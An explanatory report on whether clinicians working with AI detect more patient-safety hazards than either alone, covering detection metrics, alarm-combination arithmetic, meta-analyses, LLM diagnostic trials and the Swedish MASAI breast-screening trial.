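# Do clinicians and AI systems together detect more patient-safety hazards than either alone?

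## What is being detected, and what does "better together" mean?

Patient safety deals with harm caused by health care itself, such as a wrong drug, an infected catheter or a warning sign that nobody followed up. Nurses, doctors and pharmacists have always detected most of these problems, helped by bedside monitors, double checks and incident forms. Many hospitals now also use artificial intelligence (AI) software that scores patients for their risk of getting worse, screens prescriptions, or reads clinical notes for signs of harm. Staff usually decide what to do about each alert. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) observes that most people assume such a combination should do better than the person or the software alone, since otherwise one would use the better of the two. Researchers can test this assumption, but only after defining what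 counts as a hazard, what counts as finding one, and what the combination has to beat.

### Hazards, near misses and adverse events

Patient-safety terms are defined inconsistently. One survey found 17 definitions of "error" and 14 of "adverse event". *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009) later defined 48 terms for the World Health Organization (WHO), and its hospital examples are still useful.

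A **hazard** is anything in a patient's care or condition that could cause harm if nobody notices it in time. For example, a defibrillator is a hazard from the moment it stops working, even if the team that brings it to an emergency finds that the patient doesn't need it. A **near miss** is an incident that could have harmed a patient but did not, such as when someone connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line and a colleague spots the mistake before the transfusion starts. An **adverse event** is an incident that did cause harm, such as when the wrong blood runs in and the patient dies of the reaction. Near misses and adverse events together make up **safety events**.

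Institutions define these terms differently. Under the WHO terms, a near miss never reaches the patient, so a transfusion of the wrong blood that happens to be compatible is classed separately as a "no harm incident". PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer on the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, counts any case in which only chance or early detection prevented injury. Its example is a nurse who gives a man's pills to his roommate, who recognises that they are not his and returns them. Health.mil's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023), from the US military health system, is broader still and includes unsafe conditions as well as events. Two hospitals with identical care could therefore report different numbers of near misses. This report uses "near miss" in the broader sense of any incident that could have done harm but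 did not.

A second boundary, between harm from care and harm from the underlying disease, matters more for AI. The WHO terms reserve "healthcare-associated harm" for injury that arises from care. By that definition, a patient whose pneumonia worsens overnight has not suffered a safety event, though a ward that fails to notice may well have caused one. The definition of hazard used here includes the worsening pneumonia because much hospital AI is meant to detect such deterioration. Some of the literature leaves such cases out. For example, *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues, 2025) reviews AI for managing clinical risk but excludes studies that predict cardiac arrest, on the ground that they do not concern medical error.

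### Watching patients, checking prescriptions, searching records

The oldest use of software to detect patient-safety hazards is monitoring patients in real time. An early warning system calculates a risk score from vital signs and other data in the patient's record, and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. De Micco and colleagues also describe work on data from wearable devices and pressure sensors, and on predicting falls and pressure injuries. Time is short in this kind of monitoring, and an alert doesn't detect anything new if the nurse has already called the doctor.

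Prescriptions are ideally checked before the drug reaches the patient. The software compares each order with the patient's data and with past orders, and flags those that look wrong. One project in the review by De Micco and colleagues tested a hybrid system that ranked prescriptions so that the riskiest came up for checking first. Another trained models on ordering errors that prescribers had caught themselves. The person checking is often a pharmacist with a long queue, and much of the benefit may come from reordering that queue.

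Programs can search discharge notes, nursing notes or staff reports for passages that suggest past harm. Some sort existing reports by type, for instance separating late pharmacy deliveries from dispensing errors. Others look for incidents that no one reported, which matters because most errors never enter a reporting system. By the time the software finds such a case, the patient has usually gone home or already been harmed, so any benefit goes to later patients.

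### Counting what a detector finds

All three kinds of monitoring have the same four possible outcomes. In an invented example, a hospital runs an early warning system over 1,000 patient-days, and a careful review afterwards finds a real hazard on 50 of them.

| | Real hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alerts | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| System stays silent | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

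**Sensitivity** is the share of real hazards that the detector finds (40 of 50, or 80%). A **false alarm** is an alert with no hazard behind it (60 in this example). **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that point to a real hazard (40 of 100, or 40%). Studies of systems that work with text usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the hazard is. On a quieter ward, where only 5 of the 1,000 patient-days hold a real hazard, the same system would find 4 hazards and raise about 63 false alarms if it still caught 80% of hazards and had the same false-alarm rate. Only about 6% of its alerts would then be real. Staff who see mostly false alarms tend to respond less to all alerts (alert fatigue).

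Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, hides most of this. The system in the table is right on 930 of 1,000 patient-days (93%), but a system that never raised an alert would be right on 950 (95%). Accuracy is nonetheless the field's most common measure. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of the 73 diagnostic studies with outcomes they could quantify, 39 used accuracy as the main measure and 12 used sensitivity. The choice of measure makes little difference when positive and negative cases are about equally common, but it determines whether a result is meaningful when hazards are rare.

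Some researchers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.53 for the system in the table. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used a version that gives severe errors more weight than mild ones when they tested AI advice on real consultation cases. The weighting is sensible because missing sepsis is more dangerous than missing a vitamin deficiency. Any such score still depends on a judgement about how many false alarms one extra detection is worth, and a hospital with two nurses on a night shift might accept fewer.

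Calculating any of these numbers also requires knowing which hazards were real, and in patient safety that is often a matter of judgment. According to PSNet, even highly trained reviewers who read the same chart independently usually agree only moderately on whether an adverse event occurred. If the reviewers miss a hazard that the software found, the correct alert is counted as a false alarm. If the software misses it too, the hazard isn't counted at all, and every sensitivity estimate comes out too high.

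### Augmentation and complementarity

Suppose now that the ward's staff find 30 of the 50 hazards without the software, the software alone finds 40, and staff and software together find 36. This is **augmentation**, meaning that clinicians with AI do better than clinicians alone. But together they still find 4 fewer hazards than the software alone. If they had found 44 together, with no more false alarms than before, that would be **complementarity**, meaning that clinicians with AI do better than either alone. The condition about false alarms is necessary because any team can find all 50 hazards by flagging every patient.

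Vaccaro and colleagues call the stronger result "synergy", but the idea is the same. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write it as an inequality. Let L be the error that each party makes on one set of cases with known answers. The team achieves complementarity on those cases when

L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }.

The definition ties the result to a particular task, set of cases and way of working together. A hospital that changes the alert threshold, or moves the alert from a screen to a pager, has a new team whose performance is untested. Ferrario and colleagues also list what the inequality leaves out. It is only relative, so a poor clinician and a poor system can satisfy it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time and attention the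 gain requires. A team can also satisfy it overall while doing worse than one of its members for some group of patients.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments that show most clearly why the AI has to be measured alone. The same researchers ran both, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI, but one task was spotting fake hotel reviews and the other was classifying pictures of birds.

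| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI's help raised people's scores by 14 points on the hotel reviews and by 9 points on the birds. But the middle column, which gives the AI's score alone, shows that the people judging hotel reviews would have done better to copy the AI every time, while the people judging birds did better with the AI than either did alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that many studies find gains over unaided people simply because the AI was more accurate than the participants, who could improve by always following its advice. A study without an AI-alone arm cannot rule that out, however large it is.

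People working with AI can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, most of them outside medicine. People with AI beat people alone by about half a standard deviation (0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The direction matches their earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which involved mostly older kinds of AI.

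Where law or ethics rules out leaving a task to software, as it does for much of ward care, a manager may only need to know about augmentation, meaning whether staff do better with the system than without it. Testing for complementarity shows whether the person who checks the alerts adds detections or removes them.

### The three-arm comparison and its usual gaps

Settling the question requires a **three-arm comparison**, which measures clinicians alone, the AI alone and both together on the same cases. Someone other than the participants first establishes which cases contain a hazard. Clinicians then judge cases with and without the AI, often in a crossover design, where each clinician does both in random order with a break between so that memories of the cases fade. The AI-alone arm uses the AI's own alerts at a fixed threshold. A vendor's sensitivity figure from another hospital cannot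 replace this arm, because the mix of patients there may have been easier or harder.

Wu and colleagues tested physicians with and without AI, and AI systems alone, on 100 cases drawn from real written requests for a specialist's advice. Each of the 101 physicians received six cases. Physicians with AI outscored physicians without it but scored below many of the AI systems alone. Without the AI-alone scores, the results would have looked like a clear success for physicians working with AI.

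Many studies lack those scores. Strong and colleagues found that 86 of the 140 studies they reviewed compared clinicians with and without AI. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison, 36 also reported the AI's performance alone, so the other 31 can show augmentation but not complementarity. The reviewers classed about 86% of all 140 studies as positive, but they warn against reading that figure as an estimate of how well such teams work. The figure is also not a count of complementarity, because the usual comparison was with clinicians working without AI.

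Artificial cases are a subtler problem. A participant in a reading study knows there is something to find, has few interruptions, and sees far more hazards per hour than a ward nurse does. Because hazards are rarer on the ward, a system whose alerts are right 40% of the time in a test set enriched with hazards may be right 6% of the time there, and people treat such alerts differently. Being tested may also suppress the habits that worry safety researchers most, which are following wrong advice (automation bias) and looking less carefully because the software is looking (automation complacency). The trial by Wu and colleagues used real cases, but it tested written advice and involved no monitoring over time.

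Studies on live wards avoid the artificiality but tend to measure outcomes other than detection. One sepsis project in the review by Strong and colleagues tracked how often staff acted on alerts, whether they started the treatment protocol, and the death rate adjusted for patients' risk. Those outcomes matter more to patients than detection does, but they cannot show who noticed what. Deaths also depend on beds, staffing and antibiotics. If a nurse answers an alert, gives fluids and the patient recovers, the record shows an alert followed by no emergency, just as it would after a false alarm. Hospitals also won't remove nurses from a ward to test the software alone.

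### More detected, and then?

Runciman and colleagues observe that nobody can limit an incident until someone has discovered it. They use "recovery" to mean detection and the response to it together. In their example, an alarm sounds when a breathing circuit disconnects, but the patient is not safe until someone reconnects the tube.

The response can fail because staff don't see the alert, don't believe it, or see it too late. They may also already know about the hazard, so that the alert counts as an extra detection only in the software's log. Some harm can't be avoided. PSNet cites a patient who had a stroke during a justified and properly performed heart examination. In other cases, early notice reduces the harm without preventing it. PSNet describes a patient who goes home on a new diuretic with no blood test planned and returns ten days later with kidney damage and dangerously low potassium.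 A test within the week would have made the injury milder.

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, describes a trial by Wright and colleagues of an AI system that looked for diagnoses missing from patients' records. The system identified substantially more of them than standard practice did, but clinicians accepted few of its alerts, and later measures of care quality showed no significant improvement.

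When software finds hazards in old records, the institution has to respond by changing something before the next patient arrives. De Micco and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that 15% of hospital responses to reported incidents prevent future ones.

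## When can two imperfect detectors together beat the better one?

Much of the answer is arithmetic. In a hypothetical hospital, 50 of 1,000 patients have a real hazard. Clinicians working without software find 60% of the hazards (30) and raise false alarms on 2% of the other 950 patients (19). The AI alone finds 70% (35) and raises false alarms on 10% of the other patients (95). Since the AI finds more hazards, the pair must find more than 35 to beat the better detector, and the extra finds must be worth the false alarms that come with them.

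### Acting on either alarm, or only on both

The hospital could act on every alarm from either clinicians or the AI. Suppose for now that the two miss hazards independently, so that the AI catches 70% of hazards whether or not clinicians find them. Clinicians overlook 20 of the 50 hazards and the AI catches 14 of those, so together they find 44. False alarms add up in the same way. Clinicians raise 19, and the AI adds false alarms for 10% of the 931 hazard-free patients whom clinicians did not flag, for a total of about 112.

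Or the hospital could act only when clinicians and the AI both raise the alarm. Clinicians find 30 hazards and the AI catches 70% of those, so together they find 21. Only about 2 patients get a false alarm, because both would have to be wrong about the same patient.

| | Hazards found (of 50) | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 30 | 19 | 61% | 96.1% |
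| AI alone | 35 | 95 | 27% | 89.0% |
| Either raises the alarm | 44 | 112 | 28% | 88.2% |
| Both must agree | 21 | 2 | 92% | 96.9% |

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call these rules "diagnostic alertness" and "diagnostic skepticism". They note that requiring agreement may be more accurate than clinicians alone when a condition is rare, because it removes false alarms. The table shows this, but the rule with the highest accuracy misses 29 of the 50 hazards.

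Requiring both detectors to agree can never find more hazards than the worse detector finds alone, but it can help confirm a suspicion. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients, where the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm on 1% of healthy patients. A flag from one means a 6.5% chance that the patient has the disease, while independent flags from both raise it to 83.1%. A hospital might reasonably send a nurse to check when either raises an alarm, and reserve risky treatments for cases where both do.

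In one common way of using hospital AI, staff judge the AI's alerts but don't search for hazards themselves. This is close to the agreement rule, because a hazard counts as found only when the AI flags it and a clinician accepts the flag. At most, the pair can find the 35 hazards the AI flags, and it finds 21 if clinicians accept 60% of the true alerts. The pair can find more than the AI alone only if someone also checks patients the AI hasn't flagged.

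### When both miss the same hazards

In practice, clinicians and AI are unlikely to miss hazards independently. If nobody has charted a patient's blood pressure since noon, the nurse coming on shift and software that reads the chart may both miss the problem. Suppose the AI still finds 35 hazards in all, but catches 25 of the 30 that clinicians find instead of 21. It then catches only 10 of the 20 they overlook, and the pair finds 40 instead of 44. If the AI caught all 30, the pair would find 35, the same as the AI alone.

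The general formulas need only three quantities. Let h be the share of hazards that clinicians find, a the share that the AI finds, and b the share that both find. Then the share that the pair finds is

either may raise the alarm: h + a − b

both must agree: b

If the clinician and the AI miss hazards independently, the share that both find is b = h × a, where h is the share the clinician finds and a is the share the AI finds. The either rule, which counts a hazard as found if at least one of them flags it, then finds 1 − (1 − h)(1 − a) of the hazards. With h = 0.6 and a = 0.7, that is 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88. The same formulas give the false-alarm rates if h, a and b are replaced with the corresponding false-alarm rates. In a real hospital, h and a are only estimates because hazards that both detectors miss go uncounted.

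The pair's largest possible gain over the better detector is the smaller of h − b, the hazards that only clinicians find, and a − b, those that only the AI finds. With independent misses these are 9 and 14 hazards, so the pair can gain at most 9. With the overlapping misses they are 5 and 10, so it can gain at most 5. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for accuracy, using a hypothetical chooser who picks the right answer whenever either the person or the AI has it. Its tasks were not medical and included judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. The perfect chooser would have been right 78.0% of the time, nearly 13 points more than the AI. The researchers then tested rules for choosing, based mostly on how confident each party was, in 260 set-ups.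 Even the best rule for each set-up averaged 0.3 points below the better party.

How far human and machine errors overlap depends on the task. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and image-recognition networks label 4,800 pictures of objects such as boats and ovens, distorted by varying amounts of noise. Using their model, they estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's and a machine's underlying judgements, and about 0.7 between two people's. For comparison, the correlation between clinician and AI misses in the invented hospital is about 0.36 when the AI catches 25 of the 30 hazards that the clinicians catch.

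The overlap between two detectors' misses matters to a hospital deciding between software and a second human check. If two nurses each found 60% of hazards and their misses had a correlation of 0.7, the pair would find about 34 of 50 hazards, compared with 30 for one nurse alone. Steyvers and colleagues tested people and machines on pictures of objects such as ovens, which is very different from finding hazards on a ward. They also tested complementarity differently, by checking whether a person and a machine together beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. Even on that test, a weak network did not always help.

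How much the two detectors overlap depends largely on what information each has. An AI that reads the same vital signs as the nurse adds less than one that also reads ten years of blood tests, and a nurse who notices that a patient's skin has turned grey may know something that isn't in the record. Amin and colleagues model this with a pool of separate clues, some of which the AI can never reach, such as physical observations at the bedside. In their model, a better AI gathers more clues from the part it can reach, but the share of those clues that the clinician already had stays about the same. That share could change if the hospital connected a new data source or if staff shifted their attention.

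The two detectors may also be good at different kinds of hazard. Suppose 25 of the 50 hazards show up in vital signs and the other 25 mainly at the bedside, as new confusion does. Clinicians find 16 of the vital-sign hazards and 14 of the bedside hazards, while the AI finds 24 and 11, so the totals are still 30 and 35. Both do worse at the bedside, but a hospital that relied on the AI for vital signs and on clinicians for the bedside would find 38. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that such gains are possible even when both parties do worse on the same types of case, as long as their relative strengths differ enough between types. They also prove that no gain is possible if one party is at least as good on every type, assuming that the team's error rate on each type lies between the two parties' own rates. That assumption fails when the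 team acts on either alarm, because the team can then find hazards that the better party missed within a single type.

### Why a gap in ability narrows the gain

If the two detectors miss hazards independently, the gain over the better one equals the weaker one's detection rate multiplied by the share of hazards the better one misses. In the hospital, the gain is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18% of the 50 hazards, which is the 9 found above. In the next table, the average of the two detection rates stays at 65% while the gap between them widens.

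| Weaker detector finds | Stronger detector finds | Stronger alone (of 50) | Either raises the alarm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 32.5 | 43.9 | 11.4 |
| 60% | 70% | 35 | 44 | 9 |
| 50% | 80% | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| 40% | 90% | 45 | 47 | 2 |

As the gap between the two detectors widens, the pair's total rises slowly, but the stronger detector's own total rises much faster, so the weaker one adds less and less.

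A wider gap between the two detectors also leaves less room for human error. Suppose the AI is the stronger detector and clinicians decide which of its alerts to accept. In the 60/70 row, clinicians alone find 9 hazards that the AI misses, and the AI alone finds 14 that they miss. They could wrongly reject almost two thirds of those 14 before the pair fell below the AI. In the 40/90 row, clinicians add 2 hazards and the AI adds 27, so the pair falls below the AI if they wrongly reject more than about 7% of those 27. A hospital that replaces its software with a much better version may therefore find that the same staff, behaving as before, now make the combined result worse than the software's alone.

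### Telling who is right

On a ward, clinicians choose which alerts to act on, and they get some of those choices wrong. Suppose again that the clinicians' and the AI's misses are independent, but that clinicians accept only 60% of the AI's true alerts for hazards they missed. They find 30 hazards themselves and accept about 8 of the AI's other 14, so the pair finds about 38, still more than the 35 the AI finds alone.

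Suppose that clinicians also search less carefully because the AI is searching too, and find only 45% of the hazards themselves, which is 22 or 23. The AI catches about 19 of the rest, clinicians accept 11 or 12 of those, and the pair finds 34. That is more than the 30 clinicians would find without the AI, so this is augmentation, but a hospital that acted only on the AI's alerts would find 35.

The comparison that decides the matter is between the hazards that only clinicians find and the AI's finds that they reject. With the 60% search, clinicians add 9 hazards and reject 5.6. With the 45% search, they add 6.75 and reject 7.7. If q is the share of the AI's extra true alerts that clinicians accept, and h and b now describe their searching with the AI present, the pair finds more than the AI alone when

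h − b > (1 − q)(a − b).

If an AI finds 70% of hazards and clinicians accept 60% of the ones it finds that they missed, the pair finds more than the AI alone only when clinicians still find more than about 48% of hazards themselves. If that share drops to 45%, they need to accept at least 65% of the AI's additional finds.

Campagner and colleagues prove a more general version for accuracy, and the proof is correct. If clinicians never abandon an answer they share with the AI, the team is more accurate than either party alone exactly when two conditions hold. Among the cases where clinician and AI disagree, the clinician must be right more often than wrong when overriding the AI, and the AI must be right more often than wrong when the clinician defers to it. If the AI is the more accurate party to begin with, the first condition implies the second, so only the overrides need checking.

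The same authors checked this against seven sets of clinical data, mostly scans and endoscopy videos, in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone in three of the seven. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and when clinicians overrode it, they were wrong more often than right.

Clinicians can differ widely in how often they follow an AI's suggestions. In a study of knee scans, 12 radiologists worked with a simulated AI. When the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, they switched to the right answer 46 times out of 284. They also rarely followed its mistakes, adopting 21 of 223. The AI scored 80% alone, and the radiologists using it scored 77%. In a study of bowel lesions on video, 21 endoscopists adopted 827 of 1,078 correct suggestions from a real AI tool, but also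 540 of 1,494 wrong ones. The endoscopists scored 77% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 80%. The endoscopists lost many right answers by following the AI but gained more. Both studies asked about a lesion already on the screen, so neither tested whether clinicians would notice which patient needed attention.

Ferrario and colleagues note that complementarity can be calculated only after someone has established the truth. At the bedside, clinicians have to rely on indirect signs, such as how sure they feel, the AI's score, or the knowledge that the AI cannot see the patient's face. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows why a track record matters. If a decision-maker knows how their own estimates and the AI's jointly relate to the truth, any AI signal that isn't redundant can improve the decision. If the AI's quality is uncertain, improvement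 is guaranteed only when the person's errors and the AI's have at most a slight positive correlation. The allowable correlation increases with the AI's minimum quality and with the person's own error. When Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of large language models, the errors were positively correlated.

Their guarantee applies only to augmentation, but it is still relevant to a hospital with newly installed software. The vendor may have told the hospital how often the AI is right, but probably not how often it is right when that hospital's nurses are wrong.

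People can also misjudge how much evidence an AI's agreement provides. If a doctor suspects kidney trouble because of one blood result, and the AI raises its score because of the same result, the agreement adds little. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats such agreement as independent confirmation. With the AI's help, this person beats both the AI and their own unaided judgement only when the AI's ability lies within a certain band. In one illustration, the person already has two thirds of the information the AI uses, and the formulas put the band at about 0.7 to 1.1 times the precision of the person's own information. Below the band the person does better alone, and above it the AI does better alone. The model covers numerical estimates, such as risk scores, so the band does not transfer directly to yes-or-no alarms.

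Two other formal results from 2026 are less discouraging than they look. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a team that always ends up with one of its members' answers can never achieve complementarity. The proof is correct, but the comparison is with whichever member does better on each case. In the invented hospital, that standard is 44 hazards, which the either rule can only match, but the rule still finds more than the AI's 35. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give an exact limit on error correlation above which no gain is possible. However, the accompanying formula implies that a partner who flips a coin would raise a detector's accuracy from 80% to 90%, so the limit is not safe to use.

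### What the extra finds cost

Compared with the AI alone, the either rule finds 9 more hazards and raises 17 more false alarms. Most hospitals start from clinicians alone, however, and for them the rule finds 14 more hazards and raises 93 more false alarms, or nearly 7 for each extra hazard. The AI's positive predictive value is 27%, but many of its correct alerts concern patients whom clinicians have already flagged. Of its 107 alerts for patients they have not flagged, only 14 are correct (13%). If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had a hazard, the rule would add about 35 false alarms for each extra hazard found.

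Part of the gain also comes from raising more alarms, which either party could have done alone. A fairer comparison lowers each one's alarm threshold until it also raises 112 false alarms. The usual textbook model assumes that suspicion scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for patients with a hazard and one for those without. On that model, the AI alone would find about 37 hazards and the clinicians alone about 43, against 44 for the pair. The pair clearly beats the AI but barely beats clinicians who raise alarms more readily. Whether clinicians could do this depends on why they miss hazards. A lower threshold would help if they had doubts and kept quiet, but not if nobody had looked at the patient recently. In that case, the AI's alert is worth much more than the model suggests.

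A bigger improvement comes from checking the alerts well. Suppose clinicians still find 60% of hazards in their own search, review each of the 107 new alerts, and accept 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The pair then finds 38 hazards with about 28 false alarms, so 58% of its alarms are real. At the same number of false alarms, the textbook model gives 33 hazards for clinicians alone and 23 for the AI alone, so the pair beats both. This works only because clinicians can tell true alerts from false ones much better than chance and have time to review them. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about nine hours of staff time to find 8 more hazards than clinicians find alone, and those hours come out of the same shifts in which clinicians are supposed to do their own searching.

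## How often do clinicians and AI together beat both, across medicine?

Experiments with real people are less encouraging than the arithmetic. The largest early attempt to pool them covered far more than medicine. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept only those that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with a total of 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers.

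The experiments used different measures, so the researchers converted the results to one scale, Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is augmentation, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), so there was no complementarity. The result depended heavily on which of them did better alone.

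| Better party when working alone | People with AI, compared with that party |
|---|---|
| People | 0.46 better (0.28 to 0.66) |
| AI | 0.54 worse (0.37 to 0.71) |

People gained most from AI when it was stronger than they were (0.74 over working alone), but in those same experiments the team did worse than the AI alone. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the set-ups, so when the AI was stronger, the weaker judge usually had the final say. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at telling when to trust the software. Part of the teams' average shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because a baseline that always takes the higher of two noisy scores comes out slightly too high.

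The averages also combine very different results. I², which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, was 97.7%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its advice, made no significant difference overall. Strong and colleagues' review, which covers only health care, also found mixed results. Of 53 studies that examined such features, 38 reported benefits, while 22 found that some formats tired users or encouraged them to rely too much on the AI.

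Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the 0.64 is probably too high. They found no sign of it in the comparison with whichever of people or AI did better alone.

Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 empirical studies, all in health care. They found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that full complementarity, where the two together outperform either alone, was uncommon. The size of the effect depended on the clinicians' expertise and on how clinician and AI worked together. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed the case to the other. Such comparisons are usually made across different studies, so differences in the tasks may explain some of the gap.

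### Clinicians working with language models

Evidence on large language models (LLMs) is newer and much more limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched four databases up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without an LLM. Only two reported diagnostic accuracy in a form that the reviewers could pool. Across those two, clinicians with an LLM were right 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the LLM could have greatly improved or greatly reduced accuracy.

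Two studies that used composite scores for diagnosis and management gave a clearer result, a gain of 4.88 percentage points (0.65 to 9.12). But the result of a new study would probably fall anywhere between a loss of about 32 points and a gain of about 41 (the prediction interval). The LLMs saved no time on average. They improved the quality of written notes, but factual error rates stayed at roughly 26% to 36%, and a wrong fact in a patient's record is a hazard. In studies that also measured the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not consistently beat it.

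In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians worked through difficult written kidney cases, and an answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among their top three. The article also cites an earlier trial by Everett and colleagues that tested two ways of working with an AI.

| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
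|---|---|---|---|
| Nephrology cases | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |

The kidney specialists' tool closed about half the gap between the unaided clinicians and the AI, and the better of Everett's two arrangements closed two thirds. A third trial, by Goh and colleagues, found almost no benefit. Doctors with an LLM scored 2 points above doctors with conventional resources (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), while the LLM alone scored 16 points above both groups. The nephrology trial may have found a larger gain partly because its control group had no other resources to consult.

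In the nephrology trial, clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. If the suggestions were as accurate as the AI's own score implies, most of the shortfall must have come from clinicians who kept a wrong initial answer when the AI had the right one.

This evidence doesn't test whether anyone notices a problem in the first place, because somebody wrote each case, chose the relevant facts and asked for a diagnosis. A nurse with eight patients has to work out which of them need a diagnosis. We also can't infer much from an LLM's high score on written cases about how it would handle a record in which the important entry is missing.

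### How little of this concerns safety monitoring

Strong and colleagues found 140 eligible studies from January 2015 to October 2025 and sorted them by clinical task, placing some in more than one group. Diagnostic interpretation accounted for 88, treatment decisions for 26, screening and triage for 20, and paperwork for 11. The review has no category for patient-safety monitoring. The study most like a ward early warning system is the sepsis project that tracked how staff responded to alerts, which the review lists under both triage and treatment.

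The choice of search terms may explain part of this imbalance, since researchers who evaluate an alarm don't necessarily describe the nurse and the alarm as collaborators. The imbalance also reflects what is easy to study, because researchers can show a set of scans with known answers to twenty radiologists in an afternoon but can't show the same deteriorating patient to twenty nurses.

A few of the reviewed studies come close to monitoring. One played newborns' brain-wave recordings as sound, with AI guiding the playback, and compressed about an hour into about five seconds. Listeners detected whether a seizure had occurred about as accurately as experienced specialists who read the full recording. If that held up in routine care, staff could check many more babies. The result is a gain in efficiency, but it does not show that listeners and AI together find more seizures than either alone.

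### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Mammography is the best-measured analogue for detecting safety hazards. Fewer than one examination in a hundred leads to a cancer diagnosis, so radiologists look for something rare among many normal images. Many of the cancers they miss come to light later as interval cancers, which are tumours diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. Some interval cancers grow after the examination, but others were visible on the images and overlooked.

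Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) in Sweden compared this double reading with AI-supported screening. It randomly allocated 105,934 women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, the software sorted examinations by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. The software also helped the radiologists look for suspicious findings.

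An interim analysis of 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without (P = 0.052). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The table's detection figures come from a later analysis cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the other rows come from Gommers and colleagues.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
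|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

On these figures, the AI-supported programme found more cancers without more false alarms and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. This is a strong result for a randomised trial of this size.

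The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The first two rows add up to about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other. Random allocation should have given both groups roughly the same number of tumours, so the comparison group probably has undetected tumours corresponding to most of the extra 1.2. Those tumours will either be found at a later screening round or never cause trouble. Early detection is useful in the first case but leads to needless treatment in the second.

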